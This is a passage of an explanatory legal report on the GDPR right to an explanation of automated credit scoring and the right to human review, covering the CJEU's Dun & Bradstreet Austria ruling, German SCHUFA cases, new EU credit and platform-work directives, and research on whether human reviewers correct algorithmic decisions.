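That ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. She then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out what exactly the agency must hand over, and appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed at least:

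- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

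The Vienna judges wanted a way to check the information the agency had sent CK, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. They reasoned that the right of access would be useless if an agency could send out incorrect information without anyone noticing. In early 2022 they referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court put it on hold until it had decided *SCHUFA*, and answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won.

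### What the Court of Justice required

Some language versions of Article 15 ask for useful or relevant information, others for important information, and the English "meaningful" can also suggest that people should be able to understand it. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also considered the provision's purpose, reasoning that people who cannot understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot make full use of their rights to comment on it and contest it. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, and the judges concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

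The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data the software used and how. This duty applies even if the system is complicated. Sending the formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not follow either.

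The judges added that a national court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if the controller says how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that this "could in particular be appropriate". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, goes further than the judgment by treating this information as part of the standard.

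The two assessments of CK conflicted. If the agency had produced a different profile for the phone operator, it had to give her that profile and explain how it reached a different result.

The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. CK can see her own data under the general right of access, but the judgment gives her no clear right to the formula, and other people's scores would have to go to an authority or court first. She may therefore understand the explanation she is given but be unable to check whether it is true.

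### Three letters to Marta

The bank, its scoring system and the letters below are invented. Marta earns €1,900 a month, pays €570 a month on other debts and has missed two payments in the past year. The software awards up to 100 points and rejects anyone with fewer than 60, and it gave Marta 48.

The first letter fails:

> We assessed your application using a recognised statistical method. It weights your income, financial commitments, payment history and other data by importance. We cannot give further details because they are confidential.

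The bank could send this explanation to every applicant it rejects. Marta can't tell from "among other data" what the software used, and she learns nothing about how it treated her own figures. A page of coefficients would also fail, because it would contain too much technical detail for her to understand.

The second letter should pass:

> Our software rejected your application, and no employee took part in the decision. It used three facts about you. You received 8 of 30 points for your payment record because you missed two card payments, in March and June. You received 24 of 40 for your income of €1,900 a month and 16 of 30 for your debt payments of €570 a month. Your total was 48 points, and we lend only to applicants with at least 60. Missed payments weigh heavily because customers who have missed payments recently have more often failed to repay us. We got the information about your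 card payments and debts from a credit agency, and your income from your application form.

Marta can now see what to check and where the bank got it. She still doesn't know what would have been enough, which a third letter could tell her:

> If you had not missed either payment, you would have had 70 points and we would have approved the loan. If you had missed only one, you would have had 59 points and we would still have refused it. With your current payment record, you would have needed an income of at least €2,500 a month for us to approve it.

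This letter is the most useful for contesting the refusal. If Marta can prove that she paid in March, she gains 11 points but is still one short, so she would also need to look into June or find income that she left off the form. But a bank that sent only the third letter could choose which changes to mention. It might tell her about income and leave out a postcode that lowered her score just as much. It is safer for a bank to send the second and third letters together.

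The arithmetic is also simpler than in many real systems, where the effect of a higher income may depend on the applicant's debts. When it does, the bank has to rerun the software with the changed figures, and the result holds only for that combination.

### When the controller claims a trade secret

Controllers used to decide for themselves that an explanation would reveal too much. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a controller that believes the information needed for an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose, up to all of it. The person must receive at least some information.

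Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of weighing access against secrecy.

The consumer-law blog fairly calls the procedure a first step, since consumers still have no direct claim to the weighting of their data once an agency objects. If Marta's bank regarded its points as secret, she would have to wait for a regulator or judge to look at them, which can take a long time, as it did in CK's case. The bank would have to defend its claim of secrecy before someone who had seen the points.

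The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade association for Austrian financial service providers twelve days after the judgment. It expected a high standard and thought a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, because the answer has to concern the individual's own case. It also reminded agencies that it could fine them for failing to inform people or for failing to cooperate, for instance by keeping an alleged secret from it. The Dutch AP published draft guidance on explanation in April 2026.

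### What SCHUFA has to explain

German regional courts disagreed in the weeks after the judgment. On 4 April 2025, LG München II (2025) held that people have no right to the logic of a score unless there is a decision under Article 22, and that an agency may keep its algorithm secret. On 29 April, LG Bayreuth (2025) ordered an explanation of which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy did not prevent this. The Munich court's holding that the right depends on an Article 22 decision has held up better than its holding on secrecy.

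The administrative court in Wiesbaden decided OQ's case on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after she applied for a loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the 137-page ruling. In July 2018, OQ had asked for €5,000 from EasyCredit, a loan brand of the German bank TeamBank. SCHUFA calculated her score of 85.96% with a model built only for EasyCredit, whose customers default more often than most, and TeamBank classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk". She had no record of payment problems and had met her mortgage commitments.

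SCHUFA's answer was that EasyCredit borrowers are riskier in general. This may explain why the whole scale was harsh, but it does not explain why OQ did badly on it. The court held that SCHUFA must:

- identify the data it actually used, including any about her neighbourhood
- rank them by their influence on the score
- explain why they help to predict creditworthiness
- describe how changes in them would have altered the result
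- clarify why 85.96% counted as a high risk

SCHUFA may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret. But the court saw no plausible reason for more secrecy than that, because SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would replace more than 250 possible factors with twelve published criteria that people could use to calculate their own scores.

OQ's case was against the Hessian supervisory authority, not SCHUFA, so the ruling requires the authority to make SCHUFA comply but lets the authority choose how. The court also allowed an appeal.

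Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, took up the question on 21 October 2026 in a case against SCHUFA. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that a man had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent its clients over twelve months. For inquiries by the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA gave no reason for the difference. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weighting of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how much it reveals.

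The Bundesgerichtshof set this order aside, and four such cases must go back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The court's reasoning still supports the headline of taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026), which said that SCHUFA must become more transparent. A list of data types with marks from "++" to "–" is not enough. SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at the marks, how it weights the data types against each other, and why scores differ so widely. It cannot refuse simply by invoking a trade secret.

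The judges found both phrases in the Dresden order too vague. The wording matters because CK won a vaguely worded order in 2019, and the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already fulfilled it. The judges also held that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about a scoring model's scientific reliability. Marta could thus learn how heavily the software counts missed payments, but not how well the model predicts default. The Wiesbaden requirement to explain why each factor is predictive comes close to requiring information about reliability, and may be at least partly overturned on appeal.

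The Bundesgerichtshof agreed with the Austrian Verwaltungsgerichtshof that a person has no right to this explanation unless the score decisively affected a decision about him. A score that SCHUFA calculates only for his own information does not count. But the German judges made the decisive effect much easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company turned him down at around the same time, a court will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Pfitzer reports that the judges gave no weight to banks' legal duty to assess borrowers independently, although the Munich higher regional court had done so in 2025.

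### Whether software can explain software

A points system like the one Marta's bank uses is easy to explain. But many lenders use models that even their developers cannot read directly, and computer scientists have built tools to explain such models from outside. State and colleagues asked legal experts what they thought of these explanations.

They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on German credit data. It predicted each applicant's risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and granted the loan if the risk was below 0.5. They used three tools to explain its decisions. SHAP gives each fact about an applicant a positive or negative number for its contribution to the result, rather like the points in Marta's second letter. DiCE generates similar applicants who would have received the opposite decision, and LORE produces a rule that led to the decision and another that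 would have reversed it. DiCE and LORE are closer to the third letter.

Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They had mixed views on legality, and the researchers could not say that any one tool complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights, and the CJEU came to take the same approach.

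Nine people are too few to rank the tools, and they evaluated raw output that a bank could rewrite in plainer language. The study also assumed that the bank was honest and that its explanations matched the model. The judges in Vienna could not make those assumptions about the score CK had received.

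## How to provide human intervention when someone asks for it

Marta now knows why the bank's software refused her, and she disagrees with the decision. Her bank statement proves that she made the March card payment on time. She did miss the June payment, but only because her employer paid her late that month. She wants someone at the bank to consider both facts.

Article 22(3) gives Marta the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Each right is of little use without the others. A reviewer who never hears from her has only the information the software used, and comments she submits on a form can't change the decision unless someone with the power to change it reads them.

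Marta has these rights because the bank relies on the contract exception. She would also have them if it relied on her consent. If a law authorised the decision instead, she would use the equivalent safeguards in that law, which may have its own forms and deadlines.

### From the refusal to the reply

Marta can't ask for a review unless she knows that she has the right to one. Articles 13 and 14 list rights that a controller must tell people about, such as access and erasure, but human intervention is on neither list. However, Article 12 requires controllers to make it easier for people to use their rights, including those in Article 22. A bank that mentions human review only deep in its privacy notice therefore risks breaching Article 12, though it could argue that Articles 13 and 14 don't require it to mention review. The Working Party guidelines recommend that the message delivering the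 decision include a link to an appeals process, a timescale and a named contact. Controllers often do much less. The Austrian energy supplier's rejection email referred the customer to the credit agency, and X did not tell Danny Mekić that it had restricted his account.

The GDPR prescribes no form for the request, and Marta does not have to mention Article 22. If she answers the refusal with "I paid in March, can somebody check this?", she has asked for a human, given her view and contested the decision. The bank needs to train all its staff to recognise such messages. It can also set up a special form, which gets requests to the right desk quickly, but some people will still ring or reply to the email. The bank may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who she is, and it cannot charge her unless the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Some controllers have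 no effective way for people to make these requests. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority found that the delivery company Foodinho, part of Glovo, had no suitable measures to let riders obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions.

Next, the bank has to choose a reviewer. The Working Party guidelines call for someone with the authority and ability to change the decision, who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant supplies. An analyst who could have decided the application originally would qualify, but a helpdesk employee who can only read out the reason for a refusal would not.

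The analyst needs to see the application, the points, the credit agency's entries and Marta's bank statement. She must also be able to correct the payment record and override the 60-point limit. If she only deletes the March entry and runs the software again, Marta gets 59 points and another refusal. The software has no field for an employer who pays late, so June will count in Marta's favour only if a person considers it.

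Veale and colleagues point out that a review needs meaningful human input of its own, or its result is as open to contest as the original decision. A bank may be tempted to just rerun the software, because that is quick and looks like a review. On this view, though, the bank has then made a second solely automated decision, and the person affected can ask for human intervention again.

Article 12 gives the bank one month from receiving the request to tell her what it has done. If she writes on 10 March, the answer is due by 10 April. The bank can take two more months, until 10 June, if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell her and explain why by 10 April. A single loan file is unlikely to be complex enough to justify an extension. An automatic acknowledgement does not meet the deadline, because it doesn't tell her what action the bank has taken.

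If the bank refuses to review the decision at all, it must give its reasons within the month and tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. The GDPR is less specific about a review that ends in another refusal. If the analyst really did decide, the new decision is no longer solely automated, so Marta's right to an explanation may not extend to the analyst's reasons. The bank should give them anyway:

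> An analyst has reviewed your application. She corrected the March entry and accepts that your employer was late paying you in June. She still refused the loan because your debt payments take up 30% of your income and the new instalments would raise this to 41%.

Marta can dispute the 41% figure. If the bank had written only that it had reviewed the application and stood by its decision, she could not tell whether anyone had opened her bank statement. The bank would also have little to show a supervisory authority.

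The GDPR does not suspend a decision while a person reviews it. This makes little difference to a refused loan, since the bank is unlikely to lend the money in the meantime, but it can be expensive for someone whose account a platform has closed. A driver who earns €600 a week loses about €2,600 if the platform takes the full month. By workers' own accounts, such closures are often mistaken. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, where nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing.

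While it reviews a decision to close an account, a platform can keep the decision in force, suspend it, or replace it with something milder, such as leaving the account open but withholding disputed payments. Strong evidence of fraud is a good reason to keep the account closed, while a low customer rating usually is not. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, people who dispute the accuracy of their data can also demand that the controller restrict its use of those data until it has checked them. For a rejected loan applicant, this would stop the bank from using the disputed data in a new decision, but would not get them the loan.

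### Deciding again or looking for mistakes

The GDPR does not specify whether the reviewer must decide afresh or only check for errors, and Marta's result would depend on which the reviewer does. An analyst who only checks for errors corrects the March entry, confirms that the software added up the points properly, and refuses the loan because the score is 59. An analyst who decides afresh asks whether the bank should lend to Marta, and may well conclude that one late payment caused by an employer is no reason to refuse.

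The wording gives some support to the narrower reading. "Intervention" is a weaker word than "decision", and lawmakers could have written that people are entitled to a new decision by a human. The contract exception may also support this reading. It exists because some controllers cannot have a human decide every case, and a duty to do so on request might seem to defeat its purpose.

However, the workload is smaller than that argument suggests. If 15 of the 300 applicants whom Marta's bank refuses each day ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the bank needs five hours of one analyst's time a day. The right to express a point of view also makes more sense if the reviewer decides afresh. Few people can point to a wrong figure in their file, but many more have circumstances that the software did not take into account. If the reviewer is not allowed to consider those circumstances,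 most people have nothing useful to tell her.

The fuller reading is therefore better, and it fits the Working Party's demand for an assessment of all the relevant data, although the Court of Justice left the point open in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A fresh decision is not necessarily a better decision. Green (2022) concluded in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms as reliably as such policies assume.

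The GDPR does not stop the reviewer from using the same score again, and a score can be useful evidence. But a reviewer who has only the score will nearly always reach the same result. Her decision would then draw strongly on the score, so under SCHUFA a credit agency's score would still be an automated decision after the review. She can rely on the score much less by deciding from payslips and bank statements before she looks at it, a technique the Dutch AP suggests for human involvement before a decision is made.

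### When one company scores and another refuses

Article 22(3) entitles people to human intervention "on the part of the controller". If a credit agency calculates a score and a lender then refuses a loan, each is the controller for its own decision. The agency's reviewer can correct an entry and recalculate the score, but only the lender can grant the loan. The lender's reviewer can do so despite the score, but cannot change it and may be unable to explain it.

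The KSV1870 customer had this problem: the agency improved his score, but only the energy supplier could give him a contract.

Article 22(3) is also hard to apply to credit agencies, because it covers decisions based on a contract or explicit consent, and agencies usually have neither with the borrower. Without them, a score that counts as a decision is lawful only if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. If no law does, the GDPR sets out no procedure for reviewing the score. The borrower is usually better off starting with the lender, which can change the outcome. But the lender owes no human intervention under Article 22 if one of its employees took a meaningful part in the refusal.

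### Two directives with more detailed duties

For consumer loans and platform work, EU lawmakers have since written more specific rules. Both directives apply alongside the GDPR.

| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with serious effects, based on contract or consent | Credit decisions whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing | Decisions with significant effects that an automated system takes or supports |
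| Who must respond | The controller | The creditor | The platform |
| Deadline for the reply | One month, or three in some cases | None in the article | Two weeks |
| Date of application | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

#### Loans

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, defines human intervention as a set of rights against the creditor. The consumer can:

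- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- express her own point of view
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan

The creditor must inform consumers of this right, so Marta would no longer have to find out by herself that she can ask. When it rejects an application, it must also tell the applicant without delay that the assessment used automated processing, that she has a right to "human assessment", and how to contest the decision.

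The right is also much wider than the one in Article 22. It applies even if an analyst took part in the refusal, so the lender cannot avoid it by adding human involvement. The consumer also does not have to prove that the refusal was serious. The Munich court thought a shop's refusal to sell on invoice hardly mattered, but lenders can no longer rely on that argument for credit covered by the directive. *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the Austrian retail association Handelsverband, explains that the new rules cover "buy now, pay later" offers.

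The phrase "human assessment" suggests a fresh decision, and so does reviewing the assessment as well as the result. The directive also requires lenders to consider income and expenses and prohibits them from relying on credit history alone, so an analyst who only checks that the agency reported the right score has not repeated the assessment. However, according to Recital 56 in the text published by the Council of the EU, a review need not end in a loan.

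The directive also requires the creditor to respond itself, rather than refer the consumer to the agency, when an agency supplied the score. Because the creditor must explain an assessment that may depend on a score it bought, it will need a contract that requires the agency to give it enough information. Under Recital 57, a creditor that refuses someone credit after consulting a database should tell her which database it used and what categories of data it took into account. She can then ask the agency to correct a wrong entry while the creditor reviews the refusal. None of this applies to phone or energy contracts that involve no credit.

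Article 18 does not specify what authority the reviewer needs or set a deadline. The GDPR's one-month limit covers only requests under the GDPR, so if an analyst took part in the refusal, the time limit depends on national law.

#### Work through apps

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024, and its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. Article 10 requires a human to make, rather than just review later, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. This requirement has no exception for contracts or consent, but software can still allocate jobs and set pay.

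Workers can ask the platform to explain any decision covered by Article 11 and can discuss it with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to do so. If the platform suspends a worker, refuses to pay for work or makes a similar decision, it must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker or a representative can then request a review. The platform's written reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which is more than the GDPR requires. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

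The review in the Platform Work Directive is closer to a check for mistakes than the one in the Consumer Credit Directive. A driver whom the platform suspended lawfully but harshly can request a review but is not clearly entitled to a different result.

The article is headed "Human review", but its text never requires a human to carry out the review. Article 10 requires the staff who oversee and evaluate the platform's systems to have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it protects them from dismissal and discipline. These rules would have helped the Polish employment officials whose trainer warned them against correcting profiles. But the people who answer individual requests may not be the same staff, and national lawmakers would do well to apply the rules to both groups.

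The deadline for correcting a decision can also fall before the deadline for replying to a request for review. A platform has two weeks from receiving a request to reply, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If it suspends a driver on 1 March and he requests a review on 11 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 25 March. Counting the correction period from the result of the review would be more practical, but the wording points to the original suspension.

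Article 11 also excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, broadly people who sell to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. Some self-employed workers may fall into this group and so lose the two-week review, though a human would still have to make any decision to suspend them.

### Late national laws

Member states had to adopt their consumer credit laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Most missed the earlier date. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports that the Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 in January 2026. By 1 October, 16 still had not notified it of complete legislation: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland,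 Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission gave them two months to respond, after which it could take them to the Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties. Some of the 16 may already have had part of the rules in force, because the Commission counted both incomplete and missing laws.

Even fewer countries were ready for the Platform Work Directive. Only four met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consulting unions and employers or had published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries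 that had not even published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, people there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. If an app suspends a driver in Milan, he should be able to insist that a human make the decision. A driver in Berlin still has to rely on Article 22, and the platform can respond that an employee looked at his case.

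## Whether human reviewers correct automated decisions

The right to human intervention rests on the assumption that a reviewer, such as a bank analyst handling a customer's complaint, can tell whether the software was wrong. Article 22's exemption for decisions in which a person took a meaningful part rests on a similar assumption. Most of the research concerns people who see the software's recommendation before they decide. Much less of it concerns people who review a decision after a complaint.

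### Following the software too much or too little

Green explains that automation bias, or relying too heavily on automated output, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, an analyst misses a problem because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows the software's wrong advice even though the file contradicts it. The problem is older than modern AI and has a long record in aviation. A 2010 research review that Green cites found that it persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

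Better software can make human reviewers less careful. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to make an effort as the quality of the AI rises. An analyst who has checked 500 correct recommendations has little reason to read the next file closely, so she may make worse decisions with an excellent system than with a weaker one that keeps her alert.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Others override selectively, accepting only the recommendations that suit their preferences. If an analyst reverses refusals mainly for applicants who resemble her, she introduces her own prejudice through a review meant to catch the software's. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it mentions no other psychological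 bias. A lender that trains its staff only to distrust the software could increase the number of overrides based on prejudice.

### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring software. They recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data, and had them choose candidates for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him, so every remaining choice included two men from one group and one from the other.

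For the well-paid jobs, participants favoured the white candidates 49% of the time without AI advice, 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only the others. When the simulated AI had a milder bias, based on tests of real language models, participants favoured white candidates 75% of the time, compared with 25% when that bias was reversed. Neither rate differed significantly from the AI's own. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it.

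The candidates were equally qualified, so no single résumé could show a participant that a recommendation was wrong. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. It is a better test of whether they catch discrimination, which often shows only in a pattern across many decisions. The participants were not professional recruiters, though hiring experience did not significantly affect the results.

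### The Commission's own experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a larger test (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

To create a pool of applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, then play a game in which they received a loan and could repay as much or as little as they liked. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would work or repay well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" version did not.

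The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some decided alone, while others had help from one of the two versions. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Participants did not defer much to the software. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the software. They were as likely to follow the generic version, which discriminated, as the fair one. The researchers had told them which version they were using and that the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Such warnings are a common safeguard, but this one did not make participants more sceptical.

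The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with advice from the fair version. With the generic version, which strongly favoured men, professionals discriminated against women. The fair version did not remove the nationality bias. These shifts are compatible with the low rate of agreement, because a small influence in one direction adds up over thousands of choices.

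In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, the professionals' own preferences affected their choices by the same amount whether or not they had software to help them. The data therefore support a more limited claim than the paper's conclusion, which is that the professionals overrode the fair software to favour the kind of candidate they preferred.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations stop relying on individual overseers alone. Its suggestions include showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

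### Loans, courts and child protection

Studies of real decisions are more encouraging. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators. Those who could see which factors had driven the algorithm's recommendation did not disagree with it much more often than the others, but they chose better cases in which to disagree, mainly those where the factors seemed to contradict one another. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers and did not approve significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Lu gives no figures, so it is hard to judge the size of the gain.

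Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the records of a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they gathered and used more "soft" information about borrowers, which is hard to put into a database. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to the algorithm. These results concern the lender's profit, which an officer can raise without treating applicants any more fairly.

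Default judgments are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares people who checked the paperwork for such rulings with and without AI. Those with AI were right almost 90% of the time about the date of the last payment and whether the creditor had sued in time, compared with 78% for those without it. When the AI was wrong, people who used it tended to do slightly worse than people who worked alone. This automation bias was small compared with the overall gain. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions as long as its answers were accurate.

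Some experienced decision-makers hardly use the software's advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. The first randomised trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes, and the review finds no evidence so far that judges rely too much on such tools. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective college, in which giving applicants a more favourable score did not meaningfully improve their chance of admission. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where the results did not support the fear that bankers would override AI advice inefficiently.

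*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection in the United States, with a sample of 4,681, in which some staff could see an algorithm's output while deciding which reports to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced both the number of children who went to hospital because of maltreatment and the surveillance of Black children. Notes from staff discussions suggest that the algorithm led staff to focus on information that complemented it. The researchers calculated that staff and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but they did not test full automation.

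These results differ largely because the reviewers worked under different conditions. Wilson's participants had four minutes and résumés of equal quality. The child protection staff could discuss each report and had information that the algorithm did not.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Most of this work appeared after 2022, when Green argued that human oversight policies give people a task they cannot do. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Another 14 stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff could provide the oversight.

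His first, practical objection is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then expects the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. In the studies he cites, people often rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice, and explanations sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. When American judges overrode risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

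The second objection is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, defendants need a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

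Human oversight also shifts blame to the people who review a system's output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The officers were careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm, and some uses, such as facial recognition by police, might be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The algorithm could largely decide alone if it is reliable and the decision follows clear rules, while people should decide alone if the algorithm is poor and the decision depends on individual circumstances.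 In mixed cases, people would keep deciding without the algorithm unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

The newer field trials count against the broadest version of his first objection, since some reviewers clearly do improve on software. But the trials support his proposal. The child protection trial is the kind of test he wants agencies to run, and without it nobody could have known that reviewers and software together would work there. His approval stage is harder to apply to a private bank, which has no electorate.

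### Why a complaint may be different

Green also criticises review on request, which Article 22(3) provides, because it helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and it may come after the harm is done. He expects that reviewers will not improve the decisions, because people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm.

That last inference is hasty. Marta's analyst has to compare a bank statement, which the software never had, with an entry in a credit file, and she can do that without being better than the software at predicting defaults. Complaints also come from people who have a reason to think something went wrong, and there are fewer complaints than decisions, so the analyst can spend longer on each one.

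The experiments above test this reply only indirectly, because nobody in them had complained and the reviewers had no earlier refusal by their own employer to defend. The lending studies offer some support, since loan staff did best when they had extra information or could see that something in the recommendation did not fit. The reply is weaker for an applicant who brings no new facts and simply thinks the bank was too harsh. The analyst then has to second-guess a prediction, which people tend to do badly. She also works for the bank, and the Joint Research Centre's interviews give some reason to doubt that she would put fairness to Marta before the bank's interests.

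Others defend human review for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act (unrelated to the child protection trial), treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. Marta may want someone to listen to her and take responsibility for the answer, even if it is still no. Green partly agrees. He cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and he accepts that decisions involving ethics and context call for human judgment.

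Error rates cannot settle whether being heard is worthwhile. Evidence on how reviewers behave is still relevant, because an analyst who never opens the bank statement has not heard Marta, whatever the letter says. The Detroit case raises a similar doubt about responsibility. An employee who signs the refusal but had no say in the software is convenient to blame, but blaming that employee does little to help Marta.

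### How often complaints succeed

The largest published figures on reversals come from social media and other online platforms, which the Digital Services Act requires to handle complaints and report on them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions about their content or accounts through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's newer *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports full or partial reversals in 39% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The platforms report these numbers themselves, and a few very large companies dominate the total.

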